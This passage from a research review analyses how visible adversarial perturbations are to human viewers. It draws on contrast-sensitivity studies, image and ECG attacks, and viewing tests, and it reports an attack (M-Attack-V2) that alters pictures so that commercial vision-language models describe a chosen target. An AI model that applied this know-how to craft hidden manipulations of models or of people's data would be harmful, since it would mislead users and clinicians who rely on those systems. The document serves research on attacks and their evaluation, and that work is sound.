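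Deng and Karam compared their perturbations with an ordinary universal attack that could change each pixel by at most 10 steps. On a ResNet-50, the ordinary attack changed the predicted label of 84.2 per cent of pictures. Their version reached 84.9 per cent with middle frequencies alone, 91.7 per cent with middle and high frequencies, and 93.6 per cent with all frequencies. They recommend combining middle and high frequencies, which they judged nearly imperceptible. In their example pictures, the low-frequency perturbation mainly caused discoloration, and they describe earlier low-frequency attacks as easy to see even when the perturbation is small.

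The limits depend on frequency but not on the picture. A universal perturbation is the same for grass and for a blank wall, so it cannot be fitted to the masking in any particular photograph. Deng and Karam report no test with viewers. If the model were accurate, a change at twice the estimated threshold would be visible.

*AdvJND* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) estimates a just-noticeable difference (JND) for each pixel from the brightness and texture around it, then squares the estimates to widen the gap between edges and flat areas. It scales the result so that the largest change equals the budget, and reduces changes smaller than half the budget to a quarter of their size. Scaling discards the absolute thresholds, so the attack controls where the perturbation goes but doesn't keep it below what viewers can detect.

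Flat pictures were again a problem. At a budget of 0.2, or 51 steps, the ordinary repeated gradient attack reduced a network's accuracy on a set of ImageNet photographs to 1.3 per cent, and the JND version reduced it to 2.4. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes on blank backgrounds, the figures were 5.7 and 16.6 per cent. The JND limits weakened the less powerful single-step attack considerably even on the photographs, where accuracy was 43.6 per cent without them and 58.5 with them. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues compared the pictures by eye and thought that their version at a budget of 0.2 looked similar to the ordinary attack at 0.01.

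*Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for JND limits because the researchers equalised success rates before comparing visibility. They built perturbations on one network and tested them on six others. One version set limits by region, allowing larger changes in texture and in very dark or bright areas. The other set a limit for each wave in each 8 × 8 block, based partly on how much of that wave the block already contained. Ten volunteers saw each altered picture beside the original for two seconds and scored it from 1 (bad and very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion).

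| Base attack | Average success of the three versions | Score, uniform limit | Score, limits by region | Score, limits by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.8–29.8% | 1.79 | 2.88 | 3.79 |
| Repeated, with momentum | 38.6–39.5% | 2.12 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Repeated, with randomly varied inputs | 49.5–50.5% | 2.15 | 3.15 | 3.58 |

Viewers rated the adapted perturbations at least a full point higher than the uniform ones in every row, at about the same success rate. Attackers care about this trade-off between success and visibility, and the results favour adapting to the picture. The frequency version also beat the region version every time. However, no version averaged 4, the score for "slight perceptual distortion", and the uniform attack used a budget of 14 steps, so there was plenty of room to improve on it. Viewers had the original beside them, so the scores do not show whether anyone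 would notice the changes in the altered picture alone.

The two versions also perform differently depending on the target, even when their averages are equal. In the last row, the frequency version fooled the three ordinarily trained networks on 52 to 61 per cent of pictures, compared with 63 to 74 per cent for the uniform version. It fooled the three adversarially trained networks more often than the uniform version did, on 43 to 49 per cent of pictures compared with about 32. An attacker who expects an undefended model would therefore succeed less often by adapting the perturbation this way.

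Later work adapts the perturbation to the picture in other settings. *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* (2024) alters artworks so that image generators cannot learn to copy their style. It reduces the change wherever a map based on JND models predicts that viewers would see it. Changing only the face failed to protect the work, so a graded limit may be more practical than leaving whole areas untouched. *IAP* (2025) chooses the position and content of a small adversarial patch to make it less visible. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, compared altered pictures with clean ones and picked out its patches 4.2 per cent of the time, against 94.5 per cent for a comparison attack. Because the comparison attack was so easy to spot, we cannot tell from this result how much the choice of position contributed.

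### A different meaning of "smooth"

The perturbations in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* are not smooth in the ordinary sense, which is one objection to the paper. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that smoothing "has a different meaning" in their work. Their smoothing depends on the image, unlike the fixed blur that Dabouei and colleagues use, so checking whether a perturbation meets their requirement requires the image as well.

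For the row with an edge, the image-guided perturbation is the single step from the first section, half as high and with the same hard edge in the middle. Removing the high frequencies that sharpen this edge would make the perturbation smoother in the ordinary sense, but would also spread the change across both flat sides, where a viewer might see it.

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* groups Zhang and colleagues' image-guided method with low-frequency and harmonic attacks, under a heading on smooth and frequency-structured perturbations. The smoothness measures the paper proposes take only the perturbation as input, so they would give a poor score to an image-guided perturbation that varied sharply within gravel, even if the gravel hid it completely.

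A paper that cites *Smooth Adversarial Examples* to show that low-frequency perturbations are hard to notice is citing it for something it did not test, because Zhang and colleagues' experiments include no attack with a fixed blur or a DCT mask. Their paper does support the narrower claim that fine variation on flat surfaces is worth avoiding. An image-guided perturbation and a low-frequency one can look much the same on a clear sky, but they differ at edges and in texture, where the image-guided method permits the high frequencies that a low-frequency attack removes.

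## What human contrast sensitivity predicts

The results of Sharma and colleagues and of Heng and colleagues are compatible if people see medium-sized patterns best. Since the 1950s, vision researchers have measured how visibility depends on a pattern's size, mostly with simple patterns on plain screens.

### Measuring the faintest visible pattern

The usual test pattern is a grating, a set of light and dark bars whose brightness follows a sine wave. Its contrast is half the difference between the brightest and darkest points, divided by the mean brightness. At a contrast of 1 per cent, the brightest points are 1 per cent above the mean and the darkest are 1 per cent below it. The threshold is the lowest contrast at which a viewer can detect the bars. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the threshold, so a threshold of 1 per cent means a sensitivity of 100.

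Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, tested their own vision with gratings that switched on and off on a bright cathode-ray screen without changing its mean brightness. Each adjusted the contrast until he could barely detect the bars, and repeated this five or ten times for every threshold. With a pattern 2 degrees wide, contrast sensitivity peaked at 4 cycles per degree and fell at lower and higher frequencies.

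Part of the fall in sensitivity at low frequencies came from the size of the pattern. Widening it to 10 degrees raised sensitivity substantially below 3 cycles per degree, and thresholds rose whenever fewer than four cycles were visible. McCann and Hall (1980), in *Effects of average-luminance surrounds on the visibility of sine-wave gratings*, report that below 2 cycles per degree, sensitivity depends on the number of cycles and not on frequency. Sensitivity also varied between 14 and 60 with the amount of plain, average-brightness area next to the grating. In a picture of fixed size, a lower-frequency wave has fewer cycles, so the effects of frequency and number of cycles are hard to separate without enlarging the picture.

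The position of the peak varies with the viewer and the test. *Beauty and the beholder* reports individual peaks between 2 and 6 cycles per degree, with sensitivity falling sharply above the peak and more gently below it. In *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss*, 15 people with normal vision had an average peak near 2.2 cycles per degree, where they could detect a contrast of about 0.65 per cent. *castleCSF* (2024), a model fitted to data from 18 studies, also accounts for colour, brightness, flicker, the area of the pattern and its distance from the centre of gaze.

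Campbell and Robson also compared sine waves with square waves, whose bars have hard edges. A square wave is the sum of a sine wave of the same frequency and weaker, finer ones. Above about 0.8 cycles per degree, the finer waves made no difference to the threshold, and a barely visible square wave looked the same as a sine wave. At 8 cycles per degree, the contrast had to reach about 40 times the threshold before the subjects could tell the two apart. Below about 0.8 cycles per degree, the subjects detected the square wave at a lower contrast than its lowest-frequency component could explain, and could see at once that it was different from a sine wave. This gives some support to Heng and colleagues' argument for patterns without edges, but only for very broad patterns.

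### Colour has no lower fall

In *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) measured sensitivity to grey, red–green and yellow–violet patterns. Viewers saw a small striped patch in one quarter of the screen and said which quarter it was in, with no time limit. For grey patches at ordinary light levels, sensitivity peaked between 1 and 2 cycles per degree. For coloured patches, it was highest at 0.5 cycles per degree, the lowest frequency in the main test. In a follow-up that went down to 0.125 cycles per degree, sensitivity showed no systematic fall at low or medium light levels.

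*Population receptive field (pRF) measurements of chromatic responses in human visual cortex* reports the same difference in five people. Their sensitivity to brightness peaked at 2 cycles per degree, while their sensitivity to colour was highest at the lowest spatial frequencies.

An attacker who makes a grey pattern smooth enough may eventually benefit from the eye's weaker response to very low spatial frequencies. A coloured pattern gets no such benefit, however broad it is. This agrees with Heng and colleagues' advice to prefer grey. The eye is less sensitive to fine coloured patterns than to broad ones. At a brightness of 200 candelas per square metre, Wuerger and colleagues' fitted curve for red–green falls below half its maximum by 2 cycles per degree. However, they express colour contrast in terms of the responses of the eye's three types of cone, so their colour sensitivities don't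 convert directly into steps of pixel value.

### Attack settings in cycles per degree

A cosine wave with DCT index j completes j/2 cycles across a picture d pixels wide, or j/(2d) cycles per pixel. Multiplying this by the number of pixels in one degree of the visual field gives cycles per degree. A reasonable value for a desktop screen is 60 pixels per degree, which corresponds to 100 pixels per inch seen from about 87 centimetres.

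A Gaussian blur of width σ pixels multiplies the strength of a wave of f cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²), so it has no cut-off frequency. This factor is one half at f = 0.187/σ. The table uses this half-strength point for blurs and the highest frequency along either axis for masks.

| Setting | Cycles per pixel | Cycles per degree at 30 pixels per degree | At 60 | At 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
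| Finest possible stripes | 0.5 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Sharma and colleagues' 128 × 128 mask, 299-pixel picture | 0.214 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 25.7 |
| Their 32 × 32 mask | 0.054 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Guo and colleagues' r = 1/8 | 0.063 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Guo and colleagues' r = 1/32 | 0.016 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| SmoothFool, blur width 2 | 0.094 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| SmoothFool, blur width 19.3 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

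At 60 pixels per degree, the 32 × 32 mask and r = 1/8 both keep frequencies up to roughly Campbell and Robson's peak and discard the finer ones, which people see poorly. This is close to the worst possible choice for hiding a perturbation. The 128 × 128 mask and the narrower blur also keep the most visible frequencies. Only the very wide blur and r = 1/32 confine the perturbation mostly to frequencies below 1 cycle per degree, where people may be less sensitive to grey patterns.

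Attack papers often say that low-frequency perturbations are easy to see, but they don't measure it. Wang and colleagues, for example, cite another paper for the claim that these perturbations degrade a picture considerably. The contrast sensitivity curve gives a reason to expect the perturbations to be visible, at least for the cut-offs that most of these attacks use.

The comparison also depends on which frequencies the grain contains. If an unrestricted perturbation has its energy spread evenly over all DCT coefficients, about four-fifths of that energy lies above 15 cycles per degree at this viewing distance. Only 1/64 lies in the r = 1/8 band, so the perturbation is one-eighth as strong in that band as a low-frequency perturbation of equal L2 size. Campbell and Robson concluded that the visual system detects different ranges of frequency more or less independently. If so, the grain's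 many high-frequency components do little to help a viewer detect its few low-frequency ones.

### The break-even condition

A perturbation's strength divided by the viewer's threshold for it shows how far above or below the limit of visibility it is. Since sensitivity is the inverse of the threshold, this is the same as strength multiplied by sensitivity. Suppose that a smooth perturbation has to be k times as large as grain to fool the model. It is then less visible than the grain only if

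S_grain / S_smooth > k,

where S_grain and S_smooth are the viewer's sensitivities to the two patterns. Sensitivity has to fall by a larger factor than the perturbation has to grow.

Guo and colleagues' white-box result provides a value for k: at r = 1/8, the perturbation had to be about 1.6 times as large as an unrestricted one. The sensitivities can come from Watson, Solomon and colleagues (1994), in *DCT Basis Function Visibility*, who measured thresholds for the waves that make up an 8 × 8 DCT block. Each trial had two intervals, with a pattern on a grey screen in one of them, and the viewer had to choose the right interval. The threshold was the contrast at which viewers were correct 82 per cent of the time. They tested at 16, 32 and 64 pixels per degree and fitted a curve with the same peak and width to all three. For a bright screen, it is

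log₁₀(S_peak / S) = 1.728 × (log₁₀(f / 3.68))²,

where f is in cycles per degree.

At 60 pixels per degree, the r = 1/8 band ends at 3.75 cycles per degree, almost exactly at the curve's peak, so S_smooth is about equal to S_peak. Taking 15 cycles per degree to represent the grain,

log₁₀(15 / 3.68) = 0.61, and 1.728 × 0.61² = 0.64,

so S_grain is S_peak divided by 4.4. The condition asks for a ratio above 1.6, and the ratio is 1/4.4, or 0.23. The smooth perturbation is 1.6 × 4.4 ≈ 7 times as far above its threshold as the grain.

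Each perturbation is a mixture of frequencies, so representing it by a single frequency is a simplification. The curve's predictions also differ from individual thresholds by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse a sevenfold difference. On a dimmer screen, the model's peak moves to lower frequencies, which makes the result slightly worse for the smooth perturbation.

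Smoothing much further could in principle meet the condition, but the break-even point would be hard to reach at this distance with Guo and colleagues' version of a low-frequency attack. If k stayed at 1.6, sensitivity to the smooth pattern would have to fall to a seventh of its peak. On Watson and colleagues' curve, that happens at about 0.7 cycles per degree, or waves 82 pixels long, which means r ≈ 1/41. But k was already 2.4 at r = 1/16, and at r = 1/32 the attack failed on 44 per cent of pictures.

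The estimate of 0.7 also relies on extending the curve below 1 cycle per degree, the lowest frequency Watson and colleagues tested apart from uniform blocks. Wuerger and colleagues' curve for grey patterns, at 200 candelas per square metre, falls more gently. Sensitivity at 0.5 cycles per degree is still about half its peak. If that curve is extended to lower frequencies, it reaches a seventh of the peak only at about 0.2 cycles per degree, where one wave is longer than a 224-pixel picture is wide. However, their patches grew with the wavelength, which made long waves easier to detect than they would be in a picture only 3.7 degrees wide. The true figure may lie between 0.2 and 0.7 cycles per degree.

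SmoothFool's widest blurs are more plausible candidates, depending on how large those perturbations had to be.

### Thresholds in steps of pixel value

Watson and colleagues also estimated thresholds for one viewer, Solomon, at 32 pixels per degree, using patterns a quarter of a degree wide. These thresholds allow a check that does not use the curve. The third column assumes a mid-grey background and a screen whose brightness rises in proportion to pixel value. On ordinary screens, where brightness does not rise in proportion, the thresholds in steps would usually be lower.

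| Frequency, in cycles per degree | Threshold contrast | Height of the wave, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 3 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 3 |
| 14 | 7.9% | 10 |

This viewer can see a slow wave at less than a third of the strength needed to see a fine one. At a budget of 16 steps, a wave of 2 cycles per degree could reach more than five times its visibility threshold, while a wave of 14 cycles per degree could reach 1.6 times its threshold. Sharma and colleagues' impression that low-frequency perturbations were visible at 16/255 is therefore unsurprising. Images with their unrestricted perturbations could still look clean because grain spreads its strength across many frequencies, most of them finer than 14 cycles per degree on a typical screen.

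The choice of curve affects attacks that use vision models to set their limits. Deng and Karam assumed about 33 pixels per degree and used an older version of the model. At the brightness they chose, sensitivity in that version peaks at about 5.4 cycles per degree and falls steeply below that, so the limit was much looser for the slowest wave in a block than for wave number 3. With the parameters that Watson and colleagues fitted later, the slowest wave would get about the same limit as wave number 3 or a lower one. The looser limit may help explain why Deng and Karam's low-frequency perturbation caused visible discoloration. Sensitivity to colour does not fall at low frequencies, which would have made the discoloration worse.

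### Distance and zoom

Moving away from a picture raises every pattern's frequency in cycles per degree, and moving closer or zooming in lowers it. The next table repeats the worked case under four viewing conditions. Waves 4 pixels long represent grain, and waves 16 pixels long, which are at the edge of the r = 1/8 band, represent the smooth perturbation. The last column includes the factor of 1.6.

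| Pixels per degree | How to get there from 60 | Sensitivity to grain, as share of peak | Sensitivity to smooth pattern | Visibility of smooth perturbation relative to grain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Twice the distance | 4% | 68% | 30 |
| 60 | – | 23% | 100% | 7 |
| 30 | 200% zoom | 68% | 71% | 1.7 |
| 15 | 400% zoom | 100% | 25% | 0.4 |

At a distance, the grain nearly disappears while the smooth pattern stays visible. Watson and colleagues put the limit of human vision at about 60 cycles per degree, the frequency of the finest stripes a 300-dots-per-inch print can show when seen from 23 inches.

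Zooming in gradually removes the grain's advantage. At 200 per cent, viewers are about equally sensitive to both patterns, and the remaining difference is mostly due to the smooth perturbation having to be larger. At 400 per cent, the smooth perturbation is harder to notice by this calculation.

That reversal is uncertain. The smooth pattern is then at 0.9 cycles per degree, just below the range Watson and colleagues measured, and their fit was poorest at their closest viewing distance. Enlarging the picture also leaves the number of cycles in it unchanged. If McCann and Hall are right that only this number matters below 2 cycles per degree, enlarging would not make the smooth pattern fade. It would make grain much easier to see without giving the smooth pattern a clear advantage.

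Most of the attack papers that judge visibility from example pictures don't report viewing distance or magnification, so two researchers could disagree about which of two perturbations is easier to see even if both accurately describe what they saw.

### From grey screens to photographs

These thresholds come from viewers who know what they are looking for. In Peterson, Ahumada and Watson's *The Visibility of DCT Quantization Noise*, for instance, small marks showed where the pattern would appear, and a beep told the viewer about each mistake. The viewer only had to compare a plain grey area with a patterned one. This task is close to judging whether a change is visible beside the original, so the thresholds are a much weaker guide to whether somebody would notice the change in a photograph shown alone.

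The patterns in that experiment resembled perturbations more than a single grating does, because each block in an array contained the same wave at a random strength. Going from one block to a 6 × 6 array lowered the average threshold by about a quarter. The drop in typical strength was larger, since the average block in the array had only half the maximum strength. A perturbation normally covers the whole picture, so viewers may detect it at lower strengths than small-patch tests suggest. The effect applies to both smooth patterns and grain, though not necessarily equally.

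Photographs also mask changes, which could make smooth perturbations harder to notice than the contrast curve predicts. In Watson and colleagues' fitted model, a wave in the image at ten times its own threshold raises the threshold for a change at the same frequency by a factor of about two and a half. Photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies, so they may hide smooth changes better than a grey screen. The grey-screen results should apply more directly to a clear sky or a plain wall.

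The curve is also a poor guide to how objectionable a clearly visible pattern looks. Frequency affects people's judgments of strong patterns less than their ability to detect faint ones. For example, when an object moves further away, all its frequencies in cycles per degree rise, but its apparent contrast hardly changes. According to the curve, a moderately low-frequency perturbation should become visible before grain does as an attacker raises the budget, but viewers could still find the grain uglier once both are plainly visible.

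## What people detected in viewing tests

Threshold measurements with gratings predict which patterns people should see, but testing that prediction on attacks requires showing people altered inputs. The most direct comparison of smooth and ordinary perturbations used electrocardiograms (ECGs) rather than photographs. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage over time, which doctors read as a line on a chart. Neural networks now also analyze many of these recordings, including some from smart watches.

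### Clinicians and smoothed heart traces

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network that classifies short heart recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), another rhythm or noise. They found that projected gradient descent (PGD) left small square waves in the trace, which no heart would produce. PGD moves every value up or down by a fixed step, so neighbouring values can end up far apart.

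They therefore searched for a perturbation that still works after smoothing. The attacker adjusts a list of numbers θ, one for each sample in the recording, and adds

(1/5) Σᵢ (θ∗Kᵢ)

to the trace. Each θ∗Kᵢ replaces every number in θ with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and the weights follow a Gaussian curve, so nearer neighbours count for more. The five averages cover 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples. The widest spans about 63 milliseconds. No number in θ may go beyond 10 in either direction. At each step the attacker tests the smoothed result on the network and updates θ, so the smoothing is part of the search, as it is in Zhang and colleagues' image-guided attack.

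The smooth attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74 per cent of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists, one of them in cardiac electrophysiology, compared 250 altered traces with their originals and on average gave both the same diagnosis in 246.5 pairs. They also tried to pick out the altered trace in 100 pairs made with PGD and 100 made with the smooth attack. These figures come from the preprint of the work, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2020.

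| Attack | Pairs | Altered trace correctly identified | Share recognised, allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 | 95% | 90% |
| Smooth attack | 100 | 62% | 24% |

The last column assumes that the clinicians had to choose one trace from each pair. A clinician who recognises the altered trace in a fraction p of the pairs and guesses in the rest scores p + (1 − p)/2, so a score of 62 per cent corresponds to p = 0.24.

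On the smooth pairs, the electrophysiologist scored 65 per cent and the other specialist 59 per cent. Han and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 100 pairs each, the 95 per cent intervals are about 55 to 74 and 49 to 68, so the less accurate specialist may have been guessing. The fall from 95 per cent accuracy is much too large to be explained by chance in the choice of pairs, but two people are too few to show how clinicians in general would do.

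The clinicians also had to decide which trace in each pair was altered, not just see that the two differed. They could therefore have seen a difference in every pair and still scored 62 per cent. They mainly failed to recognise which trace was unnatural, and that may matter more in practice, because a doctor reading an altered trace has no original to compare it with.

Smoothing probably also made the perturbations smaller. The weights in each average are positive and add up to one, so the average can't exceed the largest value in it, and rapid changes mostly cancel. For example, a θ that alternates between 10 and −10 is reduced to values between about 0.4 and −0.4. An optimized attack would avoid such patterns, but smoothing would still likely shrink the perturbation somewhat. Part of the clinicians' difficulty may therefore have come from the size of the changes rather than their smoothness.

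A smaller perturbation is useful to an attacker only if it still fools the network. Wiedeman and Wang (2022), in *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, measured how much smoothing weakens the attack, but did not test viewers. They ran both attacks at the same limits on recordings from the same public collection. They attacked one network in an ordinarily trained group and measured the accuracy of the group's combined answer, which was 83.8 per cent without an attack.

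| Limit ε | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.5% | 74.9% |
| 50 | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| 75 | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 4.1% | 5.4% |

On heart traces, the smooth attack was weaker at every limit, but never by more than about 5 percentage points. The attacker lost much more in Guo and colleagues' test on photographs, where restricting the attack to r = 1/8 required perturbations 1.6 times as large.

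### Smoothness against L2 size

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, asked which changes to a heart trace people regard as small. Their attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong diagnosis, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does, and they ran it with several definitions of "smallest". One was the squared L2 size. Another was a smoothness measure,

d(δ) = variance of (δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁),

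which takes the difference between each value of the perturbation δ and the one before it, and asks how much those differences vary. For the eight-value rows from the first section, it gives 251 for the alternating row, 31 for the single step and 0.6 for the half cosine wave. A uniform shift scores zero. So does a steady slope, because all its differences are equal, which means that the attacker can add slow drift at no cost. A combined version added one-hundredth of the squared L2 size to this measure.

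Chen and colleagues chose smoothness because earlier studies had found that people compare line charts by their overall shape. Those studies supported using dynamic time warping, which stretches one line in time to match another before measuring the distance between them. A version that works with gradients took about 12 seconds per attack step, compared with 0.05 seconds for the smoothness measure. It also left suspicious spikes in the example the team inspected, so they did not test it on viewers.

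Fifty-seven people without medical training took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Each viewer saw an original trace with two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. Five people judged each set, and the majority choice was taken as the result.

| Comparison | Winner | Share of 600 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness or L2 | Smoothness | 81% |
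| Combined measure or L2 | Combined measure | 84% |
| Smoothness or combined measure | Smoothness | 60% |

These 57 people made all 9,000 judgements, about 158 each, so the judgements are not independent. Even so, a few participants are unlikely to account for a margin of more than four to one over L2.

This result complements the clinicians' test because the smooth attack probably made larger changes than the L2 version, which should have made them easier to notice. The L2 version searches for the perturbation with the least L2 size, so a version that searches for something else should usually produce a larger one. The success rates were also nearly equal. The L2 version reached at least 95 per cent for every combination of true and chosen diagnosis, and the other two versions reached at least 99.7 per cent. If the searches worked as intended, people judged larger but smoother changes to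 be closer to the original. Chen and colleagues do not give the sizes that would confirm this.

In a different task, three cardiologists diagnosed 48 traces shown in random order, 12 originals and 36 altered versions. All three gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original, whichever measure the attack had used. This included the L2 versions, whose small, repeated peaks Chen and colleagues had described as almost impossible in a real heart rhythm. The result shows that the perturbations did not change the medical meaning of the traces, but the task did not measure which perturbations were easiest to notice.

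The cardiologists noticed faint changes but thought they might be instrument noise. They based their diagnoses on the intervals between the main peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys. In the terms of the first section, some perturbations were noticeable but not suspicious.

### Why a line is different from a photograph

The results of both ECG studies favour smooth perturbations, but fast changes are easier to see in a chart than in a photograph. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two lists of numbers between −1 and 1 that differ by 0.1 in a few places. The difference is easy to see when the lists are drawn as lines, but much harder when they are drawn as strips of grey, where 0.1 is a twentieth of the range, or about 13 steps out of 255.

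In a photograph, a perturbation changes pixel brightness. If one pixel becomes slightly lighter and the next slightly darker, a viewer at a normal distance blurs them together and the changes cancel. On a chart, the same perturbation moves a dark line up and down on a pale background. The line keeps its full contrast however small the movement, and an upward step followed by a downward one leaves a visible notch. The eye responds weakly to fine, faint patterns, which helps to hide grain in photographs but does much less to hide the jaggedness of a line.

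A heart trace also has little texture to hide fast changes. The line is often nearly flat between heartbeats, and clinicians know the few shapes that should appear in it. But slow drift is a familiar fault of recording equipment, so a viewer can attribute it to the equipment. ECG devices filter out the slowest drift, below 0.05 cycles per second. In a photograph of gravel, by contrast, viewers expect fine irregularity but not a broad stripe. A clear sky is more like a heart trace, but Heng and colleagues found that broad stripes can still look wrong in it.

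The ECG results are good evidence that smoothing makes perturbations harder to notice when people read data as a plotted line. The same should be true of other recordings that people inspect on charts, but speech and other sounds would need listening tests.

### A low-frequency attack on photographs

Shaar and colleagues tested the attack on photographs that was most clearly dominated by low frequencies. Viewers said about four in five of its pictures had been modified, almost exactly the same share as for the pixel-based GI-FGSM. If all eight viewers judged all 50 pictures from each attack, each share is based on 400 judgements, and the two differ by one judgement.

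The smooth attack compares better with GI-FGSM when success rates are considered as well as detection. With a ResNet-50 as the substitute model, the smooth attack fooled the nine test networks 89.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 52.2 per cent for GI-FGSM. The smooth attack would therefore be much more useful to an attacker who could accept this level of detection, though neither attack would suit one who needed to avoid notice.

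Something other than smoothness may explain the difference. Shaar and colleagues' map of one perturbation shows it concentrated on the main object, whereas the pixel-based perturbations spread over the whole picture. Viewers look at the main object, so a change there may be easier to notice, although the object's own detail may also mask it. Viewers may also have reacted to damage from the autoencoder itself. The viewing test did not include pictures that had passed through the autoencoder without an attack, which would have shown how much this damage mattered.

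### Equal budgets, unequal detection

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, attacked commercial models that answer questions about pictures. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, alters a picture so that substitute models represent it like a chosen target picture. The aim is to make the commercial model describe the target. At each step, the attack averages the gradients from several random crops of the picture. This makes the search direction steadier from one step to the next, but it is not the same as blurring the perturbation.

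In one of two viewing tests, Zhao and colleagues showed people 25 altered and 25 untouched pictures in random order and asked them to label each as perturbed or clean. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, viewers caught 42 per cent of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the clean ones. With 8/255, they caught 27.4 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.9 per cent. These figures are averages over ten groups of viewers, with standard deviations between 1.6 and 2.3 percentage points.

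Detection rates from different tests are hard to compare directly, because some viewers say "modified" more readily than others. Signal detection theory, a standard method in perception research, allows for this with a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of altered pictures that viewers call modified, and F is the share of untouched pictures they call modified. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If viewers cannot tell the pictures apart, H equals F and d′ is 0. The table gives d′ for both single-picture studies, calculated from their published averages.

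| Study | Attack | Altered pictures called modified | Untouched pictures called modified | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaar and colleagues | P2FA | 88.5% | 8.5% | 2.57 |
| Shaar and colleagues | Their low-frequency attack | 81.0% | 8.5% | 2.25 |
| Shaar and colleagues | GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 8.5% | 2.24 |
| Shaar and colleagues | DiffAttack | 43.0% | 8.5% | 1.20 |
| Zhao and colleagues | M-Attack-V2, 16/255 | 42.0% | 2.0% | 1.85 |
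| Zhao and colleagues | M-Attack-V2, 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |

Viewers detected DiffAttack and M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 almost equally often, but Zhao and colleagues' viewers wrongly flagged unaltered pictures far less often, so they were better at telling altered pictures from unaltered ones. Halving the budget roughly halved d′, a proportionally larger drop than the fall in the detection rate from 42 to 27.4 per cent. The studies used different pictures and different people, so small differences between their results mean little.

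The other viewing test compared four attacks at the same budget, 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack. Zhao and colleagues told them that exactly half the pictures were perturbed and asked them to choose the 20 that looked most perturbed. In the table, the root-mean-square change comes from the published L2 sizes, which are consistent with averages over pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Success means that GPT-6 Astra, a commercial OpenAI model, gave a description matching the target picture.

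| Attack | Root-mean-square change, in steps of 1/255 | Share of pictures chosen | Success against GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 84% | 28% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 54% | 11% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 | 30% | 40% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | 32% | 60% |

All 40 pictures were perturbed and viewers had to choose half of them, so the four shares must average 50 per cent and are not detection rates. If every perturbation had been invisible, each attack would have scored about 50 per cent. The M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 pictures looked less altered than the others, but this does not mean that 70 per cent of them would pass as unaltered.

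AnyAttack and SSA-CWA changed the pictures by nearly the same amount, but viewers chose AnyAttack's 30 percentage points more often. The variation in their choices, with spreads of 4.5 and 8.5 points, is too small to explain that gap. Something about the pattern or its position must therefore matter, since neither the budget nor the L2 size predicts what people notice. M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 may have scored lower partly because their changes were smaller.

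Zhao and colleagues did not measure the perturbations' spectra, so their test does not show whether the more conspicuous attack had more low frequencies, more high frequencies or a worse match with the picture. The name SSA-CWA does not indicate which frequencies the perturbation contains. The method varies the input's spectrum during the search to make the attack transfer better, but it does not confine the perturbation to any band.

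### What an adequate viewing test requires

Researchers often support a claim of invisibility by testing a few viewers and finding no statistically significant difference between altered and untouched pictures. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) explain in *SCOOTER* that this is not enough, because the test may simply have been too small to detect a difference. To show that an attack is imperceptible, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore, then show that the true difference is smaller.

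In their procedure, people rate single pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Two one-sided tests check that the average rating of the altered pictures is no more than 0.2 below or above that of the real ones. The pictures count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. The statistical model accounts for each viewer seeing a different random selection of pictures.

Fazlija and colleagues chose the limit of 0.2 based on their own experiments, in which different groups of viewers gave the same real photographs ratings that differed by up to about that much. Simulations based on those experiments suggested that 50 viewers per attack would give stable averages. Each viewer rates 50 real and 50 altered pictures, so one attack needs about 5,000 ratings.

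Much of the procedure screens participants. They first identify figures in five colour-vision plates, and a single mistake excludes them. They must then find the altered picture in at least five of six easy pairs. The main test includes three grossly corrupted pictures and three with written instructions to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two or more of these six checks is excluded from the results. The recruitment text does not hint at the study's purpose.

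They applied this to three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, with 346 people in total, and none of the six met the standard. One was Hosseini and Poovendran's shift of hue and saturation, which Dabouei and colleagues criticised for its blue apples. Its failure shows that people can detect a change even when it adds no grain, but a mild tint might still meet the standard, since this attack allows very large shifts. DiffAttack also failed, which agrees with Shaar and colleagues' result.

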